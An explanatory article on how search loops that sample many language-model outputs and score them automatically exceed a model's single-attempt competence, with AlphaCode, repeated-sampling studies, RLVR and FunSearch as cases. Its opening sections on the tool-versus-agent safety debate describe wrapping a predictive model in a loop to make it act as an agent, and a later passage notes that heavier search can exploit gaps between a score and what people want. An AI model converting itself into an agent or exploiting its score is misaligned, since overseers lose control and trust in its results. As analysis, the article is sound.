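# How Search Loops with Automatic Evaluators Exceed a Language Model's Unaided Competence

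## The search loop and the claim that a scaffold cannot exceed its model

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and because the choice of token is partly random, the same question can get different answers. A search loop uses this variation. An ordinary computer program asks the model for many answers, tests each one automatically, keeps the best and, in many designs, gives those back to the model to improve. Since 2023, such loops have found new results in combinatorics and faster code for training AI models. The best-known examples are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind.

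The *underlying model* is the language model inside such a system, and its *unaided competence* is what it achieves in one attempt, with no outside scoring or selection. The *scaffold* is the program around the model. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, uses "scaffold" for code that surrounds a language model without changing its internals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates the "harness", which keeps the loop running, from the scaffold, which gives the model access to tools, but one word usually covers both. A *candidate* is an output sent for scoring, and the *evaluator* is whatever scores, accepts or rejects it.

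### Tools, agents and the competence bound

How much a scaffold can add matters to an old dispute about AI safety. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky argued that people should by default picture advanced AI as a tool that works out answers and leaves the acting to humans, rather than as an agent (recounted in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*). Several later safety proposals also rely on models that only predict or answer questions, including the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

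Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied to Karnofsky that tools would lose out to agents because they would be less intelligent and less efficient. Other critics doubt that the tool would stay a tool. A short program can repeatedly prompt the model for the next action, carry it out and feed back the result, and the program and model together then behave like an agent. Bengio and colleagues concede that a bad actor could convert their system this way, and Raymond D, commenting on the proposal, thought it would be easy to do even by accident.

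Defenders of predictive models answer this with the *competence bound*, the claim that a scaffolded system can be no more competent than the model it calls. If the claim is true, a developer can test a model by itself, find it too weak to do serious harm, and worry much less about what other people will build around it. If it is false, the developer has to test the model together with the scaffold, the evaluator and the number of attempts that an operator can make.

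### One turn of the loop

The search loop is much older than language models. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes new ones by altering or combining the old, scores them, and retains the best. A 2026 University of Virginia lecture on coding agents describes this as one of the oldest ideas in AI. For example, the loop can be used to look for the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of side 1. The AI researcher Jason Wei mentions this puzzle in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) as typical of the problems that AlphaEvolve handles.

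To generate a candidate, the program writes a prompt that states the puzzle and usually includes one or more earlier arrangements with their scores. The model returns a new arrangement, or a short piece of code that computes one. The evaluator then checks that the eleven hexagons don't overlap and that they all lie inside the outer hexagon, and it measures the outer hexagon's side. An arrangement that breaks the rules scores nothing. Among legal arrangements, a smaller side means a better score. The program then stores the candidate with its score and selects which stored candidates to include in the next prompt. It repeats these steps until the score stops improving or the money runs out.

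This process doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, no matter how many turns it runs. Everything the system gains is in the stored candidates, which return to the model only as text in a prompt.

The language model replaces the hand-written step that makes new candidates from old ones in classical evolutionary algorithms. That step randomly flips bits or splices two parent candidates, without regard to what the candidates are for. The model, which has trained on a great deal of code and mathematics, proposes changes that a knowledgeable person might try, so a much larger share of them is worth scoring.

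Designs differ in how much the generating step has to work with. In *repeated sampling* no candidate builds on another: the program draws $N$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to a question $x$ and keeps

$$y^* = \arg\max_i V(x, y_i),$$

where $V$ is the evaluator's score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this under the name best-of-N, and also describes a stepwise search, in which the program scores unfinished answers, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. In *evolutionary search* the model edits or combines earlier candidates that the program chose for their scores. The University of Virginia lecture covers a recent extension of this, NVIDIA's AVO (March 2026), where the generating step is an agent in its own right: it can read documentation, run the evaluator on its drafts and repair a failure before it submits anything.

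### Many attempts at the same problem

The gain from repeated sampling follows from elementary probability. Let $p$ be the chance that one sample solves the problem. One sample fails with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent samples all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. If the evaluator is exact, meaning that it accepts every correct candidate and no wrong one, a single correct candidate anywhere in the pile is enough. The loop therefore succeeds with probability

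$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, anyone who tests it a few times will conclude that it cannot solve the problem. The loop's chance of finding a solution is a little under 10% with 1,000 samples, about 63% with 10,000, and about 95% with 30,000. In the last case, the probability that every sample fails is $0.9999^{30{,}000}$, which is close to $e^{-3}$, or 0.05.

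It follows that a 95% chance of at least one success takes about $3/p$ samples, where $p$ is the chance that a single sample succeeds. A model with a tenth of the success chance can make up for this with ten times the samples. But a weak model can still make the loop impractical. At $p = 10^{-12}$ the loop needs three trillion samples, which nobody will pay for on most problems. The operator also doesn't know $p$ beforehand, and after 30,000 failures can barely distinguish a problem with a one-in-a-million success chance from one with no chance.

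The usual measure of success on a benchmark with many problems is *coverage*, or pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is correct. As $k$ grows, the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially, but coverage improves much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces this to the spread of difficulty. Some problems have a tiny probability $p$ of being solved by any one sample, and these remain after the easier ones are solved. If the density of problems near $p=0$ goes as $p^{b-1}$, the share still unsolved shrinks roughly as $k^{-b}$. With $b = 1/2$, for example, halving that share takes four times as many samples, and quartering it takes sixteen times as many.

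### Keeping partial gains

Repeated sampling keeps only the best candidate. A loop that generates new candidates from its best ones can do far better.

Suppose that a good solution needs 20 improvements, one after another, and that each has a 1-in-100 chance of appearing in a given sample. If all 20 must appear in the same sample, the chance is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$, so the loop needs on the order of $10^{40}$ samples. At a billion samples a second, that would take about $3 \times 10^{23}$ years. If instead the evaluator scores each improvement as it appears and the program keeps it, each improvement takes 100 samples on average, and all 20 take about 2,000. In 19 runs out of 20, the loop finishes within about 2,800 samples.

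In general, finding $n$ improvements with chance $p$ each takes about $(1/p)^n$ samples if the model must produce them all at once, but about $n/p$ if it finds them in stages. Working in stages makes the number of samples grow linearly with $n$ instead of exponentially. The scaffold makes this possible by giving the model a text that already contains the earlier improvements. The model then only has to write the next one, which is much easier than writing the twentyfold improvement from scratch.

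The example rests on assumptions that real problems often break. One is that partial progress shows in the score. If the score rises only when two improvements arrive together, the search must find ten such pairs, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance per sample, which takes about 100,000 samples. If five must arrive together, it takes about 40 billion. If the evaluator can report only "solved" or "not solved", it takes the full $10^{40}$. A test that checks whether a proof is complete, with no credit for half a proof, is an evaluator of this last kind.

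Every step must also have a nonzero probability. If one of the 20 steps is impossible, the loop stops there for good, however easy the other 19 are. A step with a one-in-a-billion chance takes a billion samples on average. The total number of samples therefore depends mainly on the hardest step, and the average difficulty of the steps is a poor guide to it.

The argument also assumes that each gain leaves the next one within reach of a small change. A loop can get stuck on a candidate that no small change improves, even though a quite different candidate would score higher. Designers guard against this by keeping weaker but varied candidates. According to the University of Virginia lecture, AlphaEvolve's database holds solutions in separate "niches" for this reason.

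Theoretical work on stepwise selection leads to much the same conditions. According to Stanford University lecture slides (2026) on *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich and colleagues, 2026), the error depends on whether the model gives good next steps enough probability and on the accuracy of the process reward model, which scores unfinished answers. According to the same slides, success by the standards of the sampling theory does not fully explain these methods' accuracy on mathematics problems.

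### Solving and checking

Every sample in these calculations has to be checked. If a check takes one second of computer time, checking 30,000 samples takes a little over eight hours on one machine. If each check takes an expert ten minutes, the same job takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Search is therefore worthwhile when checking a solution takes much less effort than finding one.

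Many tasks have that property, which Wei calls asymmetry of verification. In Wei's example, solving a sudoku takes many attempts to fit numbers to the constraints, but anyone can check a finished grid in moments. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points to differential equations, where a student may have no idea how the textbook arrived at a solution but can still confirm it by substituting it into the equation. Cook concludes that a language model can be acceptable as an unreliable generator if checking its output is far easier than producing it. Yang (2026), in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, adds the examples of computer code, which a program can compile and run, and formal proofs, which proof-assistant software can check.

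Other tasks lack the asymmetry or reverse it. In Wei's example, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. The worst case is something like a new diet, which anybody can propose in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general takes years.

How much easier a task is to check than to solve depends partly on preparation. Reading code for errors is slow, but once someone has written thorough tests, checking any number of programs takes almost no effort. An answer key does the same for competition mathematics. Wei describes this as doing some of the research on a task in advance. A person who writes an evaluator therefore adds knowledge of the task to the system before the model produces any candidates, and any account of what the loop achieved has to include that contribution.

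### Three answers about the bound

On one view, a scaffold cannot exceed its model because search only selects from what the model can already produce, so every idea in the final output came from the model. Letting the model reason at length before it answers, or giving it relevant papers to read, does improve what it produces, but on this view a designer can make each of these improvements only once. For demanding work such as original research, the decisive steps are choosing a hypothesis worth testing and seeing what a surprising result means. If the model almost never does one of these well, the designer needs a better model, because no practical number of samples will be enough.

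Taken literally, "what the model can produce" excludes nothing. A language model gives every possible next token some probability, leaving aside rounding and the sampling rules that cut off unlikely tokens, so every text has a chance above zero. The serious version of the claim is about cost: some outputs are so improbable, even step by step, that no realistic search will reach them. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) supplies a formal relative of this. It proves a lower limit on how far any method of selecting among a model's outputs must, in the worst case, fall short of a better policy when the scores come from an imperfect reward model. The limit depends on how well the model's own distribution covers the answers that the better policy would give. (The paper calls this "coverage" as well, in a sense different from pass@k.)

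Early measurements of agents suggested the same. METR (2024), an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, found that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised the performance of agents built on it by 26 percentage points. METR's additional work on the agents added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR called the results inconclusive and expected substantial room for improvement. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of agents on many tasks, and report that in some cases the choice of scaffold matters nearly as much as the choice of model. Neither comparison isolates the case discussed here, a loop that scores thousands of candidates with an exact evaluator.

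A second view has the bound disappear wherever a program can check outcomes. The nearest thing to a statement of it is Wei's verifier's rule, which some copies of the essay call a law. The rule is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". Wei gives five conditions for a verifiable task:

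1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking one solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them.

The list closely matches what search needs. Fast, parallel checks allow a large $N$, a check that tracks quality stands in for the exact evaluator, and a ranking makes partial progress visible. But Wei's rule, as worded, is about training, which changes the model, so someone can accept both the rule and the competence bound. Wei extends the argument to scaffolds by treating AlphaEvolve as a very clever form of guess-and-check. The aim there is to solve a single unsolved problem, so it does not matter whether the system can do anything else. Wei expected that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem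 that meets all five conditions.

Andrej Karpathy made a similar claim in November 2025, again mainly about training, that a neural network can learn to do a task extremely well if the task is verifiable. In the passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, his conditions are that one can restart the task, attempt it many times efficiently and reward the attempts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* is more guarded, treating software engineering as something of an exception among the jobs that agents do, because programs can check the output and errors are found quickly.

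The remaining answer is that the limit moves to the evaluator. A loop favours candidates that score well, so its results can be only as good as the score. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, an evaluator that wrongly passes one bad candidate in 1,000 will accept about ten wrong answers for every right one. AISafety.info describes the limits of scaffolding as unknown, but suggests that one may be that a scaffold using more computation can perform worse, because it further exploits the gap between the metric and what people want. The theorem in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* also supports this answer, since the unavoidable shortfall depends on both the reward model's error and the language model's distribution. A broader version of the answer also counts as limits the resources each check uses and the *search space*, the set of candidates that the problem's formulation allows the loop to reach.

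The three views predict different things about a loop that has stalled. If the model is the limit, a stronger model should improve the score again, but a better evaluator should not. If the evaluator is the limit, a stronger model will mostly find more bad candidates that score well, and the remedy is a finer or more accurate score. If the bound disappears, more samples should end a stall on a task that meets Wei's conditions, unless the task has no solution.

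## AlphaCode: many samples, filtered by tests

AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for coding contests, is an early and very large case of repeated sampling. DeepMind announced it in February 2022 in the blog post *Competitive programming with AlphaCode*. Contestants typically have about three hours to solve five to ten problems. Each problem is several paragraphs long, often written as a story, and includes one or more small examples of inputs with their correct outputs. The contest's server runs each submitted program on a large set of hidden tests. A program counts only if it passes all of them within limits on time and memory.

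### From a million programs to ten

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) describes models with up to 41 billion parameters, which DeepMind trained first on 715 GB of public code and then on about 13,000 past contest problems with people's solutions. For each new problem, AlphaCode sampled up to a million programs. To avoid useless near-copies, the scaffold varied the prompts, requesting half the programs in Python and half in C++ and adding random topic tags and difficulty ratings.

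The scaffold then ran every program on the example tests in the problem text and threw out those that failed, about 99% of the total. Roughly one problem in ten had no passing programs left, while many others had thousands or even tens of thousands.

Many of the surviving programs had different code but did the same thing, so the scaffold grouped them by behaviour. A separate model, trained to write test inputs, produced 50 new inputs for each problem. The scaffold put programs that gave the same outputs on all 50 in one cluster, since they probably worked in the same way. These inputs could not show which programs were right, because nobody knew the correct outputs. The scaffold then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. This order worked best in trials, perhaps because correct programs behave alike, while wrong ones fail in many different ways.

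AlphaCode submitted at most ten programs per problem. Contests penalise wrong submissions, and without a cap the system could have sent thousands of programs to the hidden tests and used the contest's judge as its filter. When the team lifted the cap in two further runs, AlphaCode's ranking improved a little, but it made an average of 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved, compared with 2.4 under the cap.

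Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode on ten contests that the website Codeforces held in December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. They simulated taking part, with 7,500 of Google's AI chips generating samples for the length of each contest. On average AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle of the field, and no computer system had done as well against human contestants before. The team estimates its Codeforces rating at 1238, higher than 72% of users who had competed in the previous six months.

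### One program against a million

The team also kept 117 recent problems for validation. On these, an average of only 0.73% of the largest model's programs passed the example tests. A correct program has to pass them, so a single program drawn at random solved fewer than one problem in a hundred. (The sampling settings favoured variety, and a model tuned for one attempt would probably do somewhat better.) With ten submissions chosen from a larger number of programs, the same model solved far more:

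| Programs drawn per problem | Solved with filtering only | Solved with filtering and clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% |

These rates somewhat overstate contest performance, because the tests in this dataset accept many programs that a contest would reject as too slow. The rates still rise by a few percentage points with each tenfold increase in samples, and so in compute.

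AlphaCode's results depended heavily on how it selected programs to submit. When the scaffold picked ten programs at random without filtering, generating more programs made no difference. Even with filtering and clustering, the system solved far fewer problems than it would have with unlimited submissions, because it often failed to submit a correct program it had written.

The underlying model also limited the results. With 100,000 samples, AlphaCode solved 69.5% of the easiest group of test problems, 7.8% of those rated 2400 to 2700, and none of the 12 hardest. One experiment suggests that the difficulty lay more in working out which program to write than in writing it. In a problem called "Mocha and Math", the story hides a simple task, combining all the numbers in a list with one standard operation. When the researchers replaced the story with a direct statement of the task, the share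 of correct programs from a smaller model rose from 12% to 55%.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor that kept AlphaCode's pipeline but replaced its models with versions of Gemini Pro. AlphaCode 2 again sampled up to a million programs per problem. Filtering left about 50,000 on average, and a second model, which estimates whether a program is correct, chose one from each of the ten largest clusters. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 contest problems, compared with 25% for AlphaCode, and did better than an estimated 85% of entrants.

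AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples per problem to match what AlphaCode had achieved with a million. Some of that gain came from better training data and selection, but much of it must be due to the stronger underlying model. Search had raised AlphaCode far above its model's unaided competence, but changing the model improved results more than any increase in samples DeepMind could practically have made.

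### Repeated sampling on other tasks

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested whether the same pattern holds more widely. They drew up to 10,000 independent samples per problem on four tasks: school word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH), formal proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify, and coding contests. They drew only up to 250 on the fifth task, a set of real issues from public software projects called SWE-bench Lite, because each sample there is a whole session in which the model explores and edits the code.

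Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues in one attempt and 56% in 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Gemma-2B, a very small model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on the contest problems. Several attempts with a weaker model could also be cheaper than one attempt with a stronger model. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite issues for about $11 in total. One attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

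For most models and tasks, a simple formula described the growth of coverage $c$ with the number of samples $k$ quite well:

$$c \approx \exp(a k^{b}),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, both negative when coverage climbs towards 100%. Over several orders of magnitude, this looks much like AlphaCode's curve, with a roughly constant gain for each tenfold increase.

The eight Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, were an exception. None of them solved a single contest problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect the models saw too little code in training. Pythia-160M, one of the smallest, did reach 57% coverage on MATH, up from 0.27% with one attempt, though some of that may be luck because only the final answer is checked.

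### Voting in place of a test

For the proofs and the two programming tasks, software can pick out the samples that pass, so higher coverage means more problems solved. Computing coverage for GSM8K and MATH required the answer key. Someone with a new question has no key and must choose among the samples another way.

A common way to select an answer is majority voting, which takes the final answer that occurs most often. Brown and colleagues tried this on their samples, along with two methods that use a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. On MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%.

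Voting levels off because, with more samples, each answer's share of the vote settles at the model's probability of giving that answer. Suppose the model gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. After 100 samples the wrong answer is almost certain to win, and another 9,900 samples only make that more certain. Voting therefore helps only when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, while the gains in coverage come mostly from rare right answers.

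AlphaCode's clustering is also a kind of vote, but only among the programs left after the example tests have removed 99% of them. AlphaCode then submits one program from each of the ten largest clusters. A better judge might filter answers to mathematics problems in the same way. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems and found it sound in more than 90% of cases, so a judge that can follow an argument could use the reasoning as evidence that an answer is correct.

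### Training on the successes

A search loop has to generate new samples for every new problem, but training can make part of the gain permanent. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model attempts each training problem several times, a program checks the answers, and an update to the weights makes the successful attempts more likely in future. This is much like repeated sampling with an exact evaluator, except that the results are used to train the model.

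A widely used version of RLVR, called GRPO, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two attempts out of eight succeed, these two get about $+1.73$ and the six failures about $-0.58$, and the update shifts probability from the failures to the successes. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (In practice a tiny constant in the denominator avoids dividing by zero.) As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, the model then learns nothing from exactly those problems that it most needs to learn.

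RLVR may give a model new abilities, or it may just make its rare successes common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that it does the second in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, giving both versions up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds.

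In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems. Its pass@1 on these rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On similar problems held back from training, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. So the trained model was nearly three times as likely to solve a new problem at the first attempt, but it failed to solve some problems in 256 attempts that the base model could. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

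Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model had simply guessed the right answers. They read its reasoning on the hardest problems and usually found at least one sound derivation. Another possibility was that the trained model had fallen behind only because its answers had become less varied. Making its sampling more random reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

Their explanation is that the space of possible texts is too large to explore at random. A program that learns Go can discover moves that nobody taught it, but a language model samples mostly what its earlier training made likely, and RLVR can reward only what the model samples. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, did raise the whole pass@k curve.

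### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Some replies question the measure. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), an attempt should count only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and RLVR does promote correct reasoning. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but deny that this shows a lack of new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it within 256 is already practically 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of the model's answers and make it lose solutions to other problems.

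Their measurements fit this account. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They score a wrong answer as −1, so an update can lower its probability even when no attempt succeeds.

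Other studies looked for abilities that the base model lacks. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images had to find its way through mazes. On the harder mazes, the base model never succeeded in up to 512 attempts. After RLVR, the model solved about 10% of mazes with two turns. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success could easily fail 512 times in a row, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that RLVR only increases the frequency of successes already seen in the base model. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on a number puzzle could solve larger puzzles than those in training, using arrangements of steps new to them.

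Other results are negative. In *OMEGA* (2025), RLVR greatly improved skills the model had practised, in one case raising accuracy from 13% by nearly 70 percentage points, but accuracy on problems that need a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that a model that had seen examples of two-part problems learned through RLVR to solve problems with three to five parts, while a model that knew the separate skills but had never seen them combined did not improve. Earlier work had found that RLVR could teach such combinations, so the question remains open.

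Cai and colleagues dealt with groups that contained no successful attempts by adding a teacher. They found the problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it on a few worked solutions to them, and then applied RLVR. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. However, the missing ideas came from outside the model, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation.

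The claim that RLVR cannot take a model beyond its base model holds up fairly well for ordinary RLVR on mathematics with models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it looks wrong as a general law. Models tended to gain new abilities when they had help reaching a first success, such as easier versions of the task or a few worked examples. Yue and colleagues themselves left open whether much more training would change the result.

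RLVR also leaves much room for search to improve results. Yue and colleagues tried six RLVR algorithms, and after each one, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

### Programming contests in 2025 and 2026

Recent contest systems use both training and search. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in September that a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the leading contest for university teams.

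*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) measures how much training and search each improved the scores of NVIDIA's Nemotron models on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, initially scored 130 points. Training on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, added 161 points, bringing it to 291. A search procedure called GenCorrect then added 177, bringing it to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. GenCorrect works in rounds, generating varied solutions, evaluating them and refining them using the feedback, whereas AlphaCode's samples were all independent.

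The 2026 olympiad, held in Tashkent in August, was a better test because the 2025 problems had helped guide the design. A system built on the larger, 550-billion-parameter Nemotron model attempted the problems during the event, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4 points out of 600, and a gold medal required 361.12. The best of the nearly 400 human contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

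## FunSearch: evolving short programs against an exact score

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023, looked for answers that nobody had yet found, whereas AlphaCode worked on problems that had already been solved. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how FunSearch used evolutionary search to find cap sets, a much-studied kind of mathematical object, larger than any that mathematicians knew. Asking a language model directly for such an object does not work, according to *FunSearch* (2026), slides by Omar Fawzi, one of the researchers.

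### Cap sets

A cap set is a set of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line. Three different points lie on a line if they sum to zero modulo 3 (that is, to a multiple of 3) in every coordinate. This happens when the three values in each coordinate are all the same or all different.

In two dimensions there are nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would break the cap set, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) lie on a line. No cap set in two dimensions has more than four points. The four-dimensional version is the card game SET, where players look for lines among 81 cards. At most 20 cards can be on the table without three of them forming a line.

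Mathematicians know the largest possible size of a cap set only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In eight dimensions, the largest known before FunSearch had 496 points. A computer search has proved that no cap set in eight dimensions can have more than 771, according to *New Method for Constructing Complete Cap Sets* (2026). There are about $10^{779}$ ways to choose 512 of the 6,561 points, far too many to try. But a program can quickly check a proposed set by taking each pair of points, working out the third point on their line and looking for it in the set. For 512 points that means 130,816 pairs, which takes well under a second.

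### A program with one function missing

In FunSearch, the model writes one short function rather than a cap set or a complete program. The researchers wrote the rest of the program, which stays fixed, and call it the *skeleton*.

The skeleton for cap sets is a greedy algorithm. It gives every point a priority, then repeatedly adds the remaining point with the highest priority to the set and rules out every point that would now complete a line, until no points remain. The model writes only the function that takes a point and returns its priority.

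Any function that runs without error therefore produces a valid cap set, though a bad function produces a small one. The evaluator only has to count the points. It accepts no false positives, and its score reflects small improvements.

The initial function gives every point the same priority. The skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order, so it chooses exactly the points that contain no 2. In eight dimensions there are $2^8 = 256$ of these. FunSearch searches for a function that puts the points in a better order.

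### Prompts, islands and resets

The model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 further trained on code but not on these problems. Each prompt contains two earlier priority functions, labelled versions 0 and 1, with the lower-scoring one first. The prompt ends with the opening line of version 2, and the model writes the rest. The scaffold draws four continuations from each prompt and runs them. In the cap set experiments, it discarded any program that crashed, took longer than 30 seconds or used more than 2 GB of memory, and stored the others with their scores.

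The scaffold divides the stored programs into ten populations, called *islands*. Both functions in a prompt come from the same island, and the new function goes back to it, so each island develops separately. Every four hours, the scaffold empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This removes populations that have stopped improving, without letting one early success take over the whole search.

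Within an island, the scaffold groups programs whose scores match on every test input. When it picks programs for a prompt, it is more likely to pick high-scoring groups, and shorter programs within a group.

### Larger sets and a better bound

FunSearch found a program that generates a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The researchers noticed that the program's first 128 points contain no zeros and that its code compares entries in mirrored positions. They used these clues to work out explicit rules for the whole set, which resemble the rules for the 112-point set that Raymond Hill found in 1973.

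Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest size grows with dimension. If $c_n$ is the largest size in $n$ dimensions, the growth rate is

$$C = \sup_n c_n^{1/n}.$$

The points without a 2 show that $C$ is at least 2, and a proof from 2017 shows that it is at most 2.756. The new set does not improve the lower bound, because it gives $512^{1/8}$, or about 2.181, while Hill's smaller set already gives $112^{1/6}$, or about 2.196. The best lower bounds at the time came from *admissible sets*, collections of vectors that describe how to combine small cap sets into very large ones. Tyrrell (2022), in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets*, had used them to raise the bound from 2.2174 to 2.2180, the first improvement in nearly two decades.

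FunSearch found an admissible set in 12 dimensions that raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers read the program and saw that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left the set unchanged. They rewrote the skeleton to search only for sets with this symmetry. This much smaller search space let FunSearch work in up to 24 dimensions, where it found an admissible set of 237,984 vectors and raised the bound to 2.2202. About four-fifths of the total gain came after the researchers changed the search space.

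The gain was the largest in 20 years, but it closed only about 0.4% of the gap to the upper bound. *X-evolve* (2025), which also combines a language model with evolutionary search, later raised the lower bound to 2.2203. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) then proved a bound above 2.2292 with a new construction.

### Packing bins

The researchers also applied FunSearch to online bin packing, a practical problem in which a program must put each item into a bin before seeing the next and use as few bins as possible. The model writes a function that scores the bins, and the skeleton puts each item in the bin with the highest score. The search started from "best fit", a standard rule that chooses the fullest bin with enough room. Another standard rule, "first fit", takes the first bin with enough room.

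The table gives the percentage of bins each method used beyond a theoretical minimum.

| Test cases | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Library, 120 items | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR-Library, 1,000 items | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull distribution, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull distribution, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The evolved rules fill a bin only when the item fits very tightly, and otherwise tend to leave more space, which avoids gaps too small to use. In the OR-Library cases, no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 18 or 19 can never be filled.

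A high score means less for bin packing than for cap sets because it is an average over sample cases, and a rule that does well on those could do badly on others. The researchers therefore tested the rules on new cases, including much larger ones, and the rules' advantage over best fit grew with the size of the case.

### Cost and reliability

The search for a full-size symmetric admissible set of 3,003 vectors in 15 dimensions took about two million programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate in the supplement to their paper that such a run costs $800 to $1,400 with StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters.

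Ernest Davis (2024) describes the best run's progress in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*. The starting function fell 1,161 vectors short of the full set. The shortfall was 468 after 840 calls to the model and 75 after 88,548 calls. Closing the remaining gap took another 1.6 million calls.

Only 4 of 140 runs on the eight-dimensional cap set, or one in 35, reached 512 points, while all 15 runs on admissible sets in the supplement improved on the earlier bound. If each cap set run cost as much as the estimate for an admissible set run, one success would cost about $28,000 to $49,000 on average.

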